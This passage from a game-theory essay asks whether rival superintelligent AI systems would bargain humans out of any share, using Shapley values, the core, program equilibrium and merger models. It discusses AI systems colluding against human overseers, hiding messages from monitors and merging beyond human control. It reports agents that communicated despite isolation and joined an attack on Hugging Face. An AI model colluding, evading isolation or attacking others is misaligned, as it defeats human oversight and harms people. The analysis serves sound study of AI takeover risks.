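Yudkowsky uses the comparison only to answer people who think that humans are safe simply because the solar system is large. He accepts that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, and that a system that wanted to keep humans alive could do so on a fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A small request is much easier to grant once a party has some reason to grant it, but its small size doesn't give the party that reason.

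Mohseni gives much the same answer to the suggestion that economic growth will make humans cheap to support. Growth shrinks the fraction of the economy that humans need, but an AI that doesn't need, fear or care about humans still loses something with every unit of resources it leaves them. He adds that the fraction might not shrink forever, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only up to a point.

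### Benefits that nobody negotiated

Even if humans have no weight in the bargain, they could gain or lose a lot depending on whether A and B reach an agreement, because agreements often affect outsiders. In Vohra and Ray's example of a cartel, three firms with costs of 2, 3 and 4 per unit sell the same product. If all three compete, the firm with the highest costs makes a profit of about 0.56. If the other two form a cartel, they cut their output and the price rises from 4.75 to about 5.33. The outsider's profit more than triples, to about 1.78, though the cartel isn't meant to help it. Customers, who are also outsiders, pay more.

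An outsider can even do better than the parties to an agreement. Vohra and Ray describe three countries that all benefit equally from any country's efforts to control pollution. If the countries are identical and act separately, each gets a payoff of 2.67. If two countries agree to do more, they get 2.89 each, while the third does no more than before and gets 3.50. But in another of their examples, three firms race to make a discovery, and two firms that pool their research overpower the one left out.

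Peace between A and B could help or harm humans. Suppose a war would kill everybody, whereas a settlement would leave people alive on resources worth 0.02 that A and B had not yet used. Humans would be far better off with the settlement, even though A and B had never discussed them. Or suppose A and B were in an armed standoff, and humans kept 0.1 because neither system would risk turning its attention from the other to take it. A settlement would free A and B to take the 0.1 and split it, leaving humans worse off even though it spared them any fighting.

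Humans can't rely on a side effect the way they can rely on a negotiated share. If A and B had promised humans 0.02 in return for something, they would lose that thing by taking the 0.02 back. But if humans have 0.02 only because nobody has taken it yet, A and B can take it whenever they find a use for it, without breaking any agreement. Humans also can't raise it to 0.03 by bargaining harder. So good reasons to want peace between AI systems are not evidence that its terms would give humans a share.

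### What humans already occupy

Humans already live on the land and run the power stations that A and B would be dividing, but in the argument so far they are outsiders asking for a share of someone else's property. One might expect a deal to leave them where they are unless someone had a reason to move them. Mohseni cites a related argument by Barnett (2024) that an AI has less reason to harm humans once it no longer needs them.

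Having held something first doesn't by itself give a party a better fallback, since a fallback need not reflect past holdings. Yudkowsky's example is the European arrival in the Americas. Trade with Native Americans could be profitable, but their labour wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on. Unlike the humans in the running example, Native Americans had weapons and allies.

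Occupying a place may not protect what its occupants depend on, either. A and B could leave every human city standing and still build a shell around the Sun that blocks the light people need to live.

Occupying resources does help humans if forcing them off would waste more than the resources are worth. Suppose humans live on resources worth 0.1 out of a total of 1. If A and B left humans alone, they would have 0.9 to divide. If forcing humans off would waste 0.03, A and B would have 0.97 to divide after doing it, so they would force them off. If it would waste 0.12, A and B would have only 0.88, so they would leave humans where they were, and humans would keep 0.1 without needing anybody's consent or goodwill.

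Even if A and B would lose only 0.03 by moving humans against their will, humans could get something for leaving voluntarily, much as a developer may pay a tenant to move out early to avoid the expense of an eviction. A and B would save the 0.03, and humans might get between a third of it and all of it, depending on the method of calculation. This gives humans modest blocking power, which would probably weaken as A and B became more capable and found ways to move people with smaller losses. Human property, labour and threats could all add to this power.

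Humans could also stay put if A and B didn't want everything. Suppose A had no use for more than 0.5 and B had no use for more than 0.4. Neither would gain from the remaining 0.1, so humans already living on it might keep it. But if only A had such a limit, B would take the rest, leaving each with 0.5. Humans could therefore keep a share this way only if every system powerful enough to take it were easily satisfied.

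Yudkowsky doubts that this would happen. He argues that companies will keep building more driven systems because they are more profitable, and that an easygoing system might itself build a successor that isn't. As an example of drive, he describes a hacking exercise in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into software that had failed to start. The model found a way to start the software and made it output the answer directly. This is good evidence of persistence at a set task, but a system can be persistent without wanting unlimited resources.

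## Could humans gain a share as the ally that tips the balance?

A and B could leave humans out because they lost nothing by doing so. Until they reach a deal, though, they are rivals, and either may want human help. Humans run power stations and chip factories, and in a war between two AI systems they might keep one side's data centres supplied. Suppose human support would add 0.1 to the fallback of whichever system had it, raising what A would get from a war from 0.3 to 0.4, or what B would get from 0.2 to 0.3. Suppose also that humans add nothing once A and B have joined forces, since the two can already obtain the whole unit. Humans still can't block a deal between A and B, but they can make either one stronger if there is no deal.

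### Paying each party for what it adds

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides what a group obtains according to what each member contributes. Shapley's *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) explains it with parties who join a group one at a time. Each party earns the amount by which its arrival raises what the group can obtain. Its Shapley value is its average earnings over all possible orders of arrival, each equally likely.

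| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | Humans add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, humans | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| A, humans, B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B, A, humans | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B, humans, A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Humans, A, B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Humans, B, A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.533** | **0.433** | **0.033** |

Humans earn something only when they join after one AI system and before the other. If they could help neither side, the averages would be 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0 for humans, the same as under Nash's rule. A and B therefore each get about 0.017 less because humans are a possible ally.

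Serrano's survey *Cooperative Games* (2007) lists the four axioms behind the Shapley value. The payoffs must add up to what all the players can obtain together. Two players who contribute the same to every coalition must get the same payoff. If we combine two games into one, each player's payoff must be the sum of its payoffs in the two. And a *null player*, who adds nothing to any coalition, must get nothing. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four.

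Dropping the null-player axiom doesn't secure humans a share if the rule still bases payoffs on players' contributions. Serrano reports a result by the economist Peyton Young, who replaced both that axiom and the one about combining games with the requirement that a player with the same contributions in two games get the same payoff in both. The Shapley value is still the only rule that qualifies. In a game where no coalition can obtain anything, symmetry and the fixed total give everybody zero. A null player in any other game makes the same contributions, namely none, so it must get zero there too. To give null players a share, a rule must base payoffs on something other than contributions, and the case for such a rule is a matter of fairness norms.

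A party with nothing to fall back on isn't necessarily a null player. In one of Shapley's examples, a landlord owns a cornfield but does no farm work, and the peasants own no land. The peasants can produce nothing without the landlord, but the Shapley value still gives a lone peasant half the crop. Humans in the standing example were null players because they had no useful property and nobody needed their labour. Contributing 0.1 to a war effort is enough to change that, at least under the Shapley value.

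### Why A and B could walk away from that division

The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by leaving. A and B can obtain 1 without humans, so any division in the core gives them the full 1 and leaves humans nothing. A and humans could obtain 0.4, so A must get at least 0.4. B and humans could obtain 0.3, so B must get at least 0.3. The core therefore contains every division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.7, B the rest and humans zero. If neither system could ally with humans, A's share could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. The possibility of such an alliance rules out the most lopsided deals between A and B, but it benefits only the AI system those deals would have disadvantaged.

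The Shapley value gives A and B 0.967 between them, but they could leave, take the whole unit and split the extra 0.033. Serrano treats the core as a prediction of what happens when any group can freely get together, and the Shapley value as a recommendation about what players should receive, though he acknowledges that authors disagree about which concept predicts and which recommends. If he is right, the 0.033 is closer to what humans would deserve for their contribution than to what they should expect.

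In the standing example, A and B can get too much together for the Shapley division to be stable, meaning in the core. *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core* (Dehez and Pacini, 2024) gives an exact test for three players. It rescales the payoffs so that each player alone gets 0 and all three together get 1. The Shapley division is then in the core exactly when the strongest pair can get no more than 1 minus a quarter of the sum of what the other two pairs can get. On that scale, humans with either AI system can get 0.2, so the limit for A and B is 0.9, but they can get 1.

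To pass the test, the example would need A and B to lose at least 0.05, in the original units, by leaving humans out. At exactly 0.05, the Shapley value would give humans 0.05, and A and B would gain nothing by leaving them out. The example fails because A and B are so self-sufficient. Dehez and Pacini found that 64% of three-player games pass, if we count only games in which groups never lose by merging and the core isn't empty, and treat all such games as equally likely.

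The Shapley value gives humans a share because of the two of the six joining orders in which they join second, and those orders might never occur. If A and B talk to each other first, neither will ever have human help without the other. Humans add 0.1 in a third of the orders and nothing in the rest. *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value* (2005) proposes measuring how much a player's contribution varies across orders by its standard deviation, which for humans is about 0.047, larger than their average contribution. Someone who thought the chance of humans joining second was 5%, rather than one in three, would put that average at 0.005.

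Self-interested parties can nevertheless reach the Shapley value by bargaining under the right rules. Serrano describes a procedure by the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. A party picked at random proposes a division, which takes effect only if everyone else accepts it. If anyone refuses, there is some chance that the proposer drops out and takes its resources with it. In the simplest version, the proposer always drops out with only its own fallback, and the remaining parties repeat the procedure. The proposer therefore has to offer each of the others what they could expect after a refusal.

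| Who proposes | What a refusal would lead to | A gets | B gets | Humans get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and humans share 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| B | A and humans share 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Humans | A and B share 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.533** | **0.433** | **0.033** |

Humans do well when A proposes because a refusal would throw A out, leaving B with only humans to work with. A real B has no reason to accept that rule. If it disliked A's offer, it could make A a counter-offer without involving humans. Another procedure in Serrano's survey, by Motty Perry and Philip Reny, allows this. Any party can speak at any time, name a group and propose a division for it, and the group leaves if all its members agree. If the core isn't empty for the whole group or any part of it, and the parties' strategies don't depend on the history of the talks, the predicted outcomes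 are exactly the core, which gives humans nothing. Two AI systems with a private channel would be closer to Perry and Reny's bargainers than to Hart and Mas-Colell's.

### Selling support to the highest bidder

Humans may do better by trading their support for a share before A and B reach terms. In Nash's theory of threats, A's payoff from the settlement rises by half of any improvement in its fallback relative to B's, so human support changes the terms even if A and B never go to war.

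| Whom humans support | A's fallback | B's fallback | A's settlement | B's settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A's settlement is 0.60 if humans side with A and 0.50 if they side with B, so A would give humans up to 0.10 for their support. B's settlement is 0.40 in the first case and 0.50 in the second, so B would also give up to 0.10. The two limits must match because the total is fixed and whatever one system gains from the alliance, the other loses.

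If A offers humans 0.01, B can offer 0.02, and so on up to 0.10. If A wins at 0.10, it keeps 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 and B gets 0.40. If B wins, it keeps 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 and A gets 0.50. Either way, A ends with 0.50, B with 0.40 and humans with 0.10. The humans' share is three times their Shapley value, even though they add nothing to the total, because A and B each give up some of their own share to keep the other from gaining the ally.

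A and B would both be better off if they agreed not to bid. Humans would then stay neutral, and A and B would settle at 0.55 and 0.45, a gain of 0.05 each. But each would be tempted to break the pact. If A secretly gave humans 0.01 while B kept to the pact, A would end up with 0.59 instead of 0.55. If B did the same while A kept to it, B would end up with 0.49 instead of 0.45. A system that expected the other to cheat would also do better to bid. Whether the pact would hold therefore depends on whether A and B could bind themselves or catch each other cheating, which the next section covers.

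Even without a pact, the humans' 0.10 share depends on assumptions that could easily fail. One is that the fallbacks affect the settlement. If war were only an outside option, human help would raise A's war payoff to 0.4, still less than the 0.5 it gets from an equal split. A and B would then split equally with or without human help, and neither would give humans anything for it. They would have reason to give humans a share if war could break out by accident, or if A and B could commit to fighting should the talks fail.

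Humans would also have to bargain over their support as a single party. Shapley describes a market in which each trader owns either one left glove or one right glove. A pair sells for $1, and an odd glove is worthless. With one left glove and eight right gloves, the Shapley value gives the owner of the left glove about $0.89 and each of the others a little over one cent. At competitive prices, a right glove would sell for nothing.

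Suppose eight human groups could each supply the full 0.1 of help. A and B would need only one group each, so the six groups without a buyer would undercut the other two. Both systems would end up with help, the two increases would cancel out in the settlement, and humans would get close to zero. Shapley points out that the crowded side of a market can improve its position by withdrawing some of its members. If right gloves outnumber left gloves by one, two owners of right gloves can stay out of the market, with or without compensation, and right gloves become scarcer than left gloves. Seven of the eight human groups would have to stay out to do the same, and A and B would have every reason to tempt them back.

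If human support took 0.1 from the enemy as well as adding 0.1 to the ally, A's settlement would range from 0.45 to 0.65, and humans would get 0.20 from the bidding. Weakening the enemy may therefore be worth as much to humans as strengthening the ally, though it also gives the enemy a reason to strike humans first. If humans could help only B, A would still give them up to 0.05 to stay neutral.

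This kind of bidding fits poorly with the theory behind the Shapley value and the core. Serrano's version assumes that outsiders can't stop a coalition from getting its payoff, and he sets aside models in which one coalition's formation affects another's prospects. Shapley warns that the usual figures may understate what a coalition is worth when a threat would also hurt the party making it, as a war would hurt both A and B. He recommends a modification by the economist John Harsanyi, which in effect credits each coalition with the settlement it would reach with everyone outside it. In the standing example, A would then be credited with 0.50 alone, because humans might side with B, and 0.60 with human help. B would be credited with 0.40 alone and 0.50 with human help.

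The Shapley value for these new figures is the same as before, with 0.033 for humans. But the core is now empty, meaning that for any division, some alliance could do better for its members. A division in the core would have to give A and B together 1, leaving humans with nothing. It would then also have to give A at least 0.60 and B at least 0.50, which add up to 1.10. If A and B make a pact to ignore humans, A and humans can both gain if A breaks it, but if the bidding goes ahead, A and B can both gain by making the pact.

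### When any two can shut out the third

The most favourable case for a weak ally is a vote. Suppose A has 49 votes, B has 49 and humans have 2, and any coalition with at least 51 takes the whole unit. No party can win alone, but any two can. In every order of joining, the second party to arrive turns a losing group into a winning one, which makes it *pivotal*. Each party arrives second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third, even though humans hold only 2 votes.

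Serrano has a similar example with two large parties of 46 seats each, one party of 5 seats and three parties of 1 seat each. The 5-seat party gets a third, the same as each large party, and the single-seat parties get nothing because no winning group needs them.

The core of this game is empty. Any pair can take the whole unit, so in a stable division each pair's shares would have to add up to the whole unit, which is impossible for all three pairs at once. If A and B agree on half each, humans can offer A 0.6 and keep 0.4. B, now left with nothing, can offer humans 0.5 and keep 0.5. A, now excluded, can offer B 0.6, and the offers never settle. Serrano reads an empty core as a sign that any agreement is fragile.

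A rivalry between AI systems would look like this only if a slight advantage decided the whole outcome. That might happen if two evenly matched systems each needed one more large data centre to overpower the other, and humans controlled that data centre. In the original example, by contrast, A and B can each get something from a war, and human support shifts the result by only 0.1.

The one-third share is also an average over alliances, and only one alliance will actually form. In *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures*, Aumann and Drèze (1974) studied how the standard solutions change if we take the division into coalitions as given. They proved that, under the Shapley value, each coalition then divides only what it can obtain itself, as if nobody else existed. If A and B join, they get 0.5 each and humans get zero. If humans join A instead, humans and A get 0.5 each and B gets zero.

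If all three pairs are equally likely to form, humans have a two-thirds chance of getting half, so their average share is one third. But A and B might pair up more often, perhaps because they can inspect each other's code and humans can't. If they pair up 80% of the time, and humans pair with each of them 10% of the time, the average human share is one tenth.

Switching to a different solution concept wouldn't help the excluded party. Aumann and Drèze consider six, including the core, and all six require each coalition to divide exactly what it obtains among its own members. A party left by itself therefore gets only what it can make alone, which is zero in this game.

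The outsider can still affect how the insiders divide their winnings, as another of their examples shows. Three players have one vote each, a fourth has two, and three votes win. The player with two votes forms a coalition with two of the others and leaves the last one out. If we ignore the outsider, the two smaller members can't win without the larger one, because they have only two votes between them. The *nucleolus*, a solution that makes the most aggrieved group's complaint as small as possible, then gives the larger player everything. But the two smaller members could also win with the outsider's vote, and if we count that option, the nucleolus gives them a quarter each and the larger player half. The outsider gets nothing in both cases. Humans could similarly give B an alternative to a deal with A, and B might use it to get better terms from A without owing humans anything.

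Having more AI systems to choose from doesn't necessarily make humans more useful either. If three systems have 33 votes each and humans have 1, any two systems win with 66, while a system allied only with humans has 34 and loses. Humans are again a null player, even though there are now three rival systems instead of two and the human vote has hardly changed.

### Do small states show that weak allies matter?

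The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein argue in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, that humanity would probably be safer with several superintelligences than with one. One of their reasons is that humanity might have influence "as part of a strategic coalition" even if most of the systems didn't share its values. They compare this with international relations, where smaller states can often exert influence through multilateral coalitions.

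They make the comparison in one sentence, without a case or a citation. The voting examples give it some support. In another of Serrano's parliaments, two large parties have 48 seats each and four small parties have 1 seat each. The Shapley value gives each small party a tenth of the total, ten times its share of the seats. In a parliament where one party has 90 seats and five parties have 2 each, the small parties get nothing, although each has twice as many seats as before. The small parties' share depends more on what the large parties can do without them than on their own size, so a state with a tiny army could reasonably hope to be courted by two evenly matched powers.

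Humans could tip the balance only if two or more AI systems stayed evenly matched. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's own model gives some reason to doubt this. In it, the first capable system wins outright if it can attack before the next one has a defence ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a provisional case that attacks will probably take less time to prepare than defences, and also less time than the gap between the first capable system and the second. Either condition is enough for a single winner. They also acknowledge that humanity could be a casualty of a long war between several systems, and an alliance would not necessarily prevent that.

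Small states also have advantages that humans might lack. The larger states that want their help usually remain rivals, so a small state that goes unrewarded one year may withhold its help the next. A and B might settle permanently, for example by building a joint successor, and after that neither would need an ally against the other. A small state can also judge a larger one's promises about as well as anyone can, since people run both governments. Humans would have to judge the promises of a system whose code they can't reliably interpret, which was Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that superintelligences would deal only with each other.

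The most important difference between humans and a small state is that a small state's contribution to an alliance, such as a harbour or a vote in an assembly, keeps its value even if its allies grow richer. The human contribution to an AI system's war effort would probably shrink as the system learned to run power stations and factories with its own machines. Humans would get the largest share by bargaining early, while A and B still depended on them and hadn't yet settled, and they would need some way to make that share last. If they waited until their help added only 0.01 to either side's fallback, competing offers from A and B would rise only to 0.01.

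## Could AI systems make and keep a deal that leaves humans out?

A and B would both gain from a pact not to bid for human support, but each would be tempted to bid in secret. Humans might therefore get a share if A and B distrust each other. But many people who worry about advanced AI think such systems would have ways of trusting each other that humans lack.

### Why rivals might find each other easier to deal with

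People sometimes propose playing AI systems off against each other. Two systems that don't share human goals probably don't share each other's goals either, so humans could reward each one for reporting on the other. The case against this plan depends on the systems understanding each other better than either understands humans, not on any loyalty between them.

One argument is that very capable systems would reason alike. Any situation and set of goals has a best action, so systems that get better at finding it should come to think in similar ways. One system, A, could then predict another, B, by examining its own reasoning, and might treat its decision to keep the pact as settling B's decision too. If A planned to cheat, it would have to expect B to cheat as well, and both would lose the benefit of the pact. Proponents compare the AI systems to two criminals who know each other well, and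 humans to a third man whom the two hardly know. When the three are questioned separately, the two criminals name the same café as an alibi because each can guess what the other will say. The third man names somewhere else and sounds like a liar, although nobody meant to betray him.

A different argument relies on code and assumes that a superintelligence would have solved the alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI system the goals one intends. A could then state its own goals exactly, and B could check the statement. Humans in this scenario haven't solved the problem, which is why A and B have goals of their own, so humans couldn't tell an honest statement from a fake. A could teach them how, but that would only add another party to share with, and humans couldn't be sure that the lesson was genuine.

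The argument from faster communication doesn't depend on exotic technology. A tribe could hold territory that two industrial powers both want. Because the powers are longtime enemies, a member of the tribe offers to help one against the other in return for protection. That power takes the offer seriously, but its diplomats meet their rivals far more often than they meet the tribe. They hint at the offer to win an unrelated point, the rivals become suspicious, and the tribe's plan, which depended on surprise, loses much of its value. Eventually the rivals learn the whole plan and make a better offer, and the two powers divide the territory between them.

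The standing example shows why the rival can always make A a better offer than humans can. Suppose humans agree to support A for 0.02. A would get 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58, and B would get 0.40. B can instead offer A 0.59 to stay away from humans and keep 0.41, which is better for both. This works at any price, because A and B can split whatever humans would have charged. The humans' offer would have raised A's share from 0.55 to 0.59, and humans would have received nothing. They could prevent this only if they closed the deal before B could respond, or if A couldn't rely on B's offer.

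Colonial history also suggests that powerful parties may not need a pact. Spanish conquistadors fought one another while conquering the Americas. A and B could likewise take everything even if they failed to cooperate.

### Promises written in code

Game theorists have a precise model of commitments that rivals can read. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before choosing the player's action. The programs form a *program equilibrium* if no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs.

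Tennenholtz's simplest program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. A version for the pact might make no offer to humans if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise bid up to 0.10 for their support. If A and B both submit this program, neither bids, and A gets 0.55 and B gets 0.45. If A submits anything else, B's program bids, and A gets at most 0.50. The pact therefore holds without a court to enforce it, even if A and B will never deal with each other again.

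Comparing texts is a fragile test, since one extra space would make two otherwise identical programs defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that look for proofs instead. One of them, DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), comes from *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022). It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none.

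Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though their need for proofs about each other seems to create an endless regress. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb explains why. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. DupocBot's code guarantees that a proof of mutual cooperation would make both copies cooperate, so such a proof exists and both copies find it.

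But two programs that can read each other perfectly don't always cooperate. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when the two meet, DupocBot always defects and CupodBot always cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two must act in opposite ways. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so it must be the one that defects. Similarly, if B kept the pact unless it could prove that A would cheat, B could lose to an A that cheated unless A could prove that B would keep the pact. Critch and colleagues had listed this match as an open problem, and they argue that even single games between such programs remain poorly understood.

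A program could also simulate its rival and copy what the rival does. To stop two such programs from simulating each other forever, each has a small probability of cooperating without running a simulation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that this method works even against programs that are hard to interpret. But it can support fewer outcomes than Tennenholtz's programs. With three players, each simulation can also start nearly two more on average, so the number of simulations can grow exponentially.

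Tennenholtz's main theorem is that readable programs can support any payoffs that are possible in the game, as long as each player gets at least the amount that the others could hold it down to. In the standing example, that covers every division in which A gets at least 0.3 and B at least 0.2. Programs that gave A 0.4, B 0.3 and humans 0.3, and started a war if the other program was different, would be an equilibrium too, because neither system could gain by changing its program alone. So being able to read each other's code would let A and B enforce either a deal that left humans out or one that included them. The deal that included humans would be more vulnerable, because A and B could both gain by changing their programs together.

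### A joint successor

A and B might not need a lasting agreement if they could become one system. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a post to a mailing list about superintelligence, starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers and staff working for the owners. Two AI systems could avoid that problem too by building a third that pursued a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they had. Dai thinks they would find it much easier to check a new system while building it than to verify what code an existing rival was running. He suggests that any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into a single one.

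The weights need some care. Suppose the successor maximises

*w* × (A's payoff) + (1 − *w*) × (B's payoff),

and each payoff is simply a share of the resources. If *w* is above 0.5, every unit of resources adds more to the total when it serves A's goals, so B's goals get nothing. If *w* is exactly 0.5, the successor has no reason to prefer one division to another. To get 0.55 and 0.45, A and B would have to write that division into its instructions or have it draw lots, with a 55% chance of pursuing A's goals. A successor that already held all the resources would also solve Powell's problem with lotteries, that the loser may not honour the draw.

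Weights work more smoothly if each party values extra resources less the more it already has. If each payoff were the square root of a party's share, a weight of about 0.525 on A's goals would give A a share of 0.55 and the other party 0.45.

Critics object that real AI systems may have no explicit function of this kind to average. Today's systems are huge arrays of numbers produced by training, and telling them to merge their goals may be no more helpful than telling two people to do so. Defenders of the merger idea reply that systems that improve themselves might come to write their goals down explicitly, to protect them from manipulation and accidental changes. They add that even without an exact formula, two systems could negotiate over a successor's values and build it together. Either could still try to sabotage the work in its own favour, so the problem of trusting a rival would return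 during construction.

Dai also considers minds that can't merge but can modify themselves. A group of them could all adopt a common goal if a trusted third party checked the changes. He wonders who would do the checking when only two groups were left, as would be the case with A and B. Humans would be the only third party available, and A and B would have little reason to trust them with the job or think them capable of it.

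Human control of A could also prevent a merger. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai argues that a system that lets humans shut down or change it and its successors probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't. B would be pooling its resources with a partner that humans could rewrite. Dai presents this mainly as a problem for safety research, since systems that stay under human control might lose out to rivals that can merge freely. In the standing example, this means the merger depends on both A and B having escaped human control.

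### How well can AI systems read each other?

An AI system that has another's code may still not know what the other will do. Sceptics say that expecting AI systems to trust each other by exchanging code is like expecting people to do so by exchanging brain scans. System A could test a copy of system B, but B might behave differently once it knew the test was over.

Systems might get round this by letting each other inspect something simpler than themselves. In the games in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write short programs to play for them, and each model can read its opponent's earlier programs. The researchers first tested whether models could understand such code by asking them to predict whether each of 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated.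 The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced almost every meaningful name in the code. In the games themselves, models told to deceive where it helped did not do much better than their opponents.

These were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are more capable. But understanding a program helps only if the program controls what happens. A could submit one that refuses to bid for human support, then make humans an offer in a private message. A short program can bind A only if A has given up every other way of making the offer.

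Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If the players don't randomise, and each can always replace its program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other player, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game without readable programs. A and B would then bid against each other again.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated the cases in between, giving programs partial information about their opponents and letting the more successful programs become more common over time. They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed. Programs differed in how confident they had to be that an opponent was the kind they would cooperate with. When they had to be 80% confident, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared,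 and every simulated population reached it. When 50% confidence was enough, the transparency threshold was 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about the text of the code. Programs that had to be certain cooperated only under complete transparency.

The exact thresholds mean little outside this set of eight tiny programs, and Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their programs and large neural networks. But their results suggest that trust between AI systems could arrive quite suddenly, at a level well short of full transparency.

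A more hopeful view is that AI systems will gradually get better at coordinating. Current systems can't merge, and people who hold this view expect humans to hand over control of the world when AI systems are only modestly better at coordinating than people are. Power would then become concentrated gradually, and humans could see the danger and pull back. Critics point out that gradual improvement can still end with systems that act as one. A steady rise in transparency could also produce a jump in cooperation, as in the simulations, which would give humans less warning than proponents of the hopeful view expect.

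While humans still control the systems, they can try to keep them apart by giving each system only the information it needs for its task, wiping its memory between tasks and having different systems criticise each other's work. Duclaux and colleagues likewise argue that people designing safeguards should control how much AI systems can learn about each other. Pessimists reply that superintelligences could hide messages in ordinary text.

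METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated communicated with one another without authorisation in July 2026, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Redwood Research (2026), whose staff took part in the investigation, one of OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of the activity, which suggests that most of the agents were copies of another model. Copies of one developer's model with similar tasks had little to bargain over, so the incident is evidence that AI systems can find ways to act together, but not that rivals with conflicting goals could agree on how to divide what they gain.

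### Fully transparent systems can still fail to agree

Even if A and B trusted each other perfectly, they would still have to settle how to divide the unit. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, models this problem in two stages in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026). In the preparation stage, each system can bind itself to rules about how it will bargain, open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, and spend time developing better ways to commit. The bargaining stage begins once each knows the single program that the other has chosen. They then announce their demands and what each will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resources accordingly. Otherwise, each does what it announced, which could mean war.

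The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information. These assumptions rule out two of the usual explanations for war. But the model doesn't assume that the systems have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments, or that they will reach an equilibrium or a cooperative solution such as the Nash bargaining solution.

DiGiovanni explains in a follow-up, *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), why such systems could still make incompatible demands. B might try to avoid a clash by reading A's program before choosing its own. But A has a reason to add a clause that demands more if B looks first, since a B that looks will probably adapt to what it finds.

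Suppose B expects A to demand 0.75 if B looks. B would then accept 0.25, because war would give it only 0.2. If B instead commits to demanding 0.45 without looking, it gets 0.45 if A's demand is compatible and 0.2 if it isn't. B does better on average by not looking if it thinks the chance of compatible demands is above 20%. If the chance is 80%, B can expect 0.40 on average, but there is a 20% risk of war.

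B could instead use a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash. A can exploit this too, by demanding more from any program that works this way.

The argument from similar reasoning would solve the problem if A and B knew that they would reach the same conclusion. DiGiovanni doubts they would know this, because two systems might follow the same theory of rational decision and still describe the situation differently, notice different evidence or use different shortcuts. He thinks capable systems would more likely fall into several clusters, and that only members of the same cluster could predict each other accurately by examining their own reasoning. A and B might be in different clusters.

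*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) summarises a result that sufficiently transparent systems have individual incentives to avoid the worst bargaining failures. They can adopt strategies that guarantee each side at least as much as it would get from its least preferred of the deals being considered. If A and B were considering only a 0.60–0.40 split and an even one, A would be sure of at least 0.5 and B of at least 0.4. If they were considering every division that both prefer to war, each would be guaranteed barely more than it would get from war.

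Two systems could also agree to simulate a war if their demands clashed, and to honour the result. This would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, the same as a lottery weighted by their odds of victory. They wouldn't have to agree on what was fair, and they would avoid the losses of a real war.

Humans would get nothing from any of these remedies, and their help would be more valuable if the remedies failed. When A and B expect to settle, human help only moves resources from one to the other, so both gain by ignoring it. In an actual war, human help would raise A's payoff from 0.3 to 0.4 without lowering B's. Both systems would then have reason to offer up to 0.1 for it, and a pact against making offers would save them nothing overall. But humans would gain this bargaining power only in a war that destroys half of everything and might kill them.

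### What the pact would need

A and B could keep their pact without merging or reading each other's minds. Suppose B has some chance of discovering a secret deal between A and humans in time to make its own bid, and that this bid would leave A with 0.50. The table shows how high that chance would have to be to deter A, depending on how much humans demand.

| Human price for secret help | What A gets if B never finds out | Chance of discovery that deters A |
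|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.59 | 44% |
| 0.02 | 0.58 | 38% |
| 0.03 | 0.57 | 29% |
| 0.04 | 0.56 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0% |

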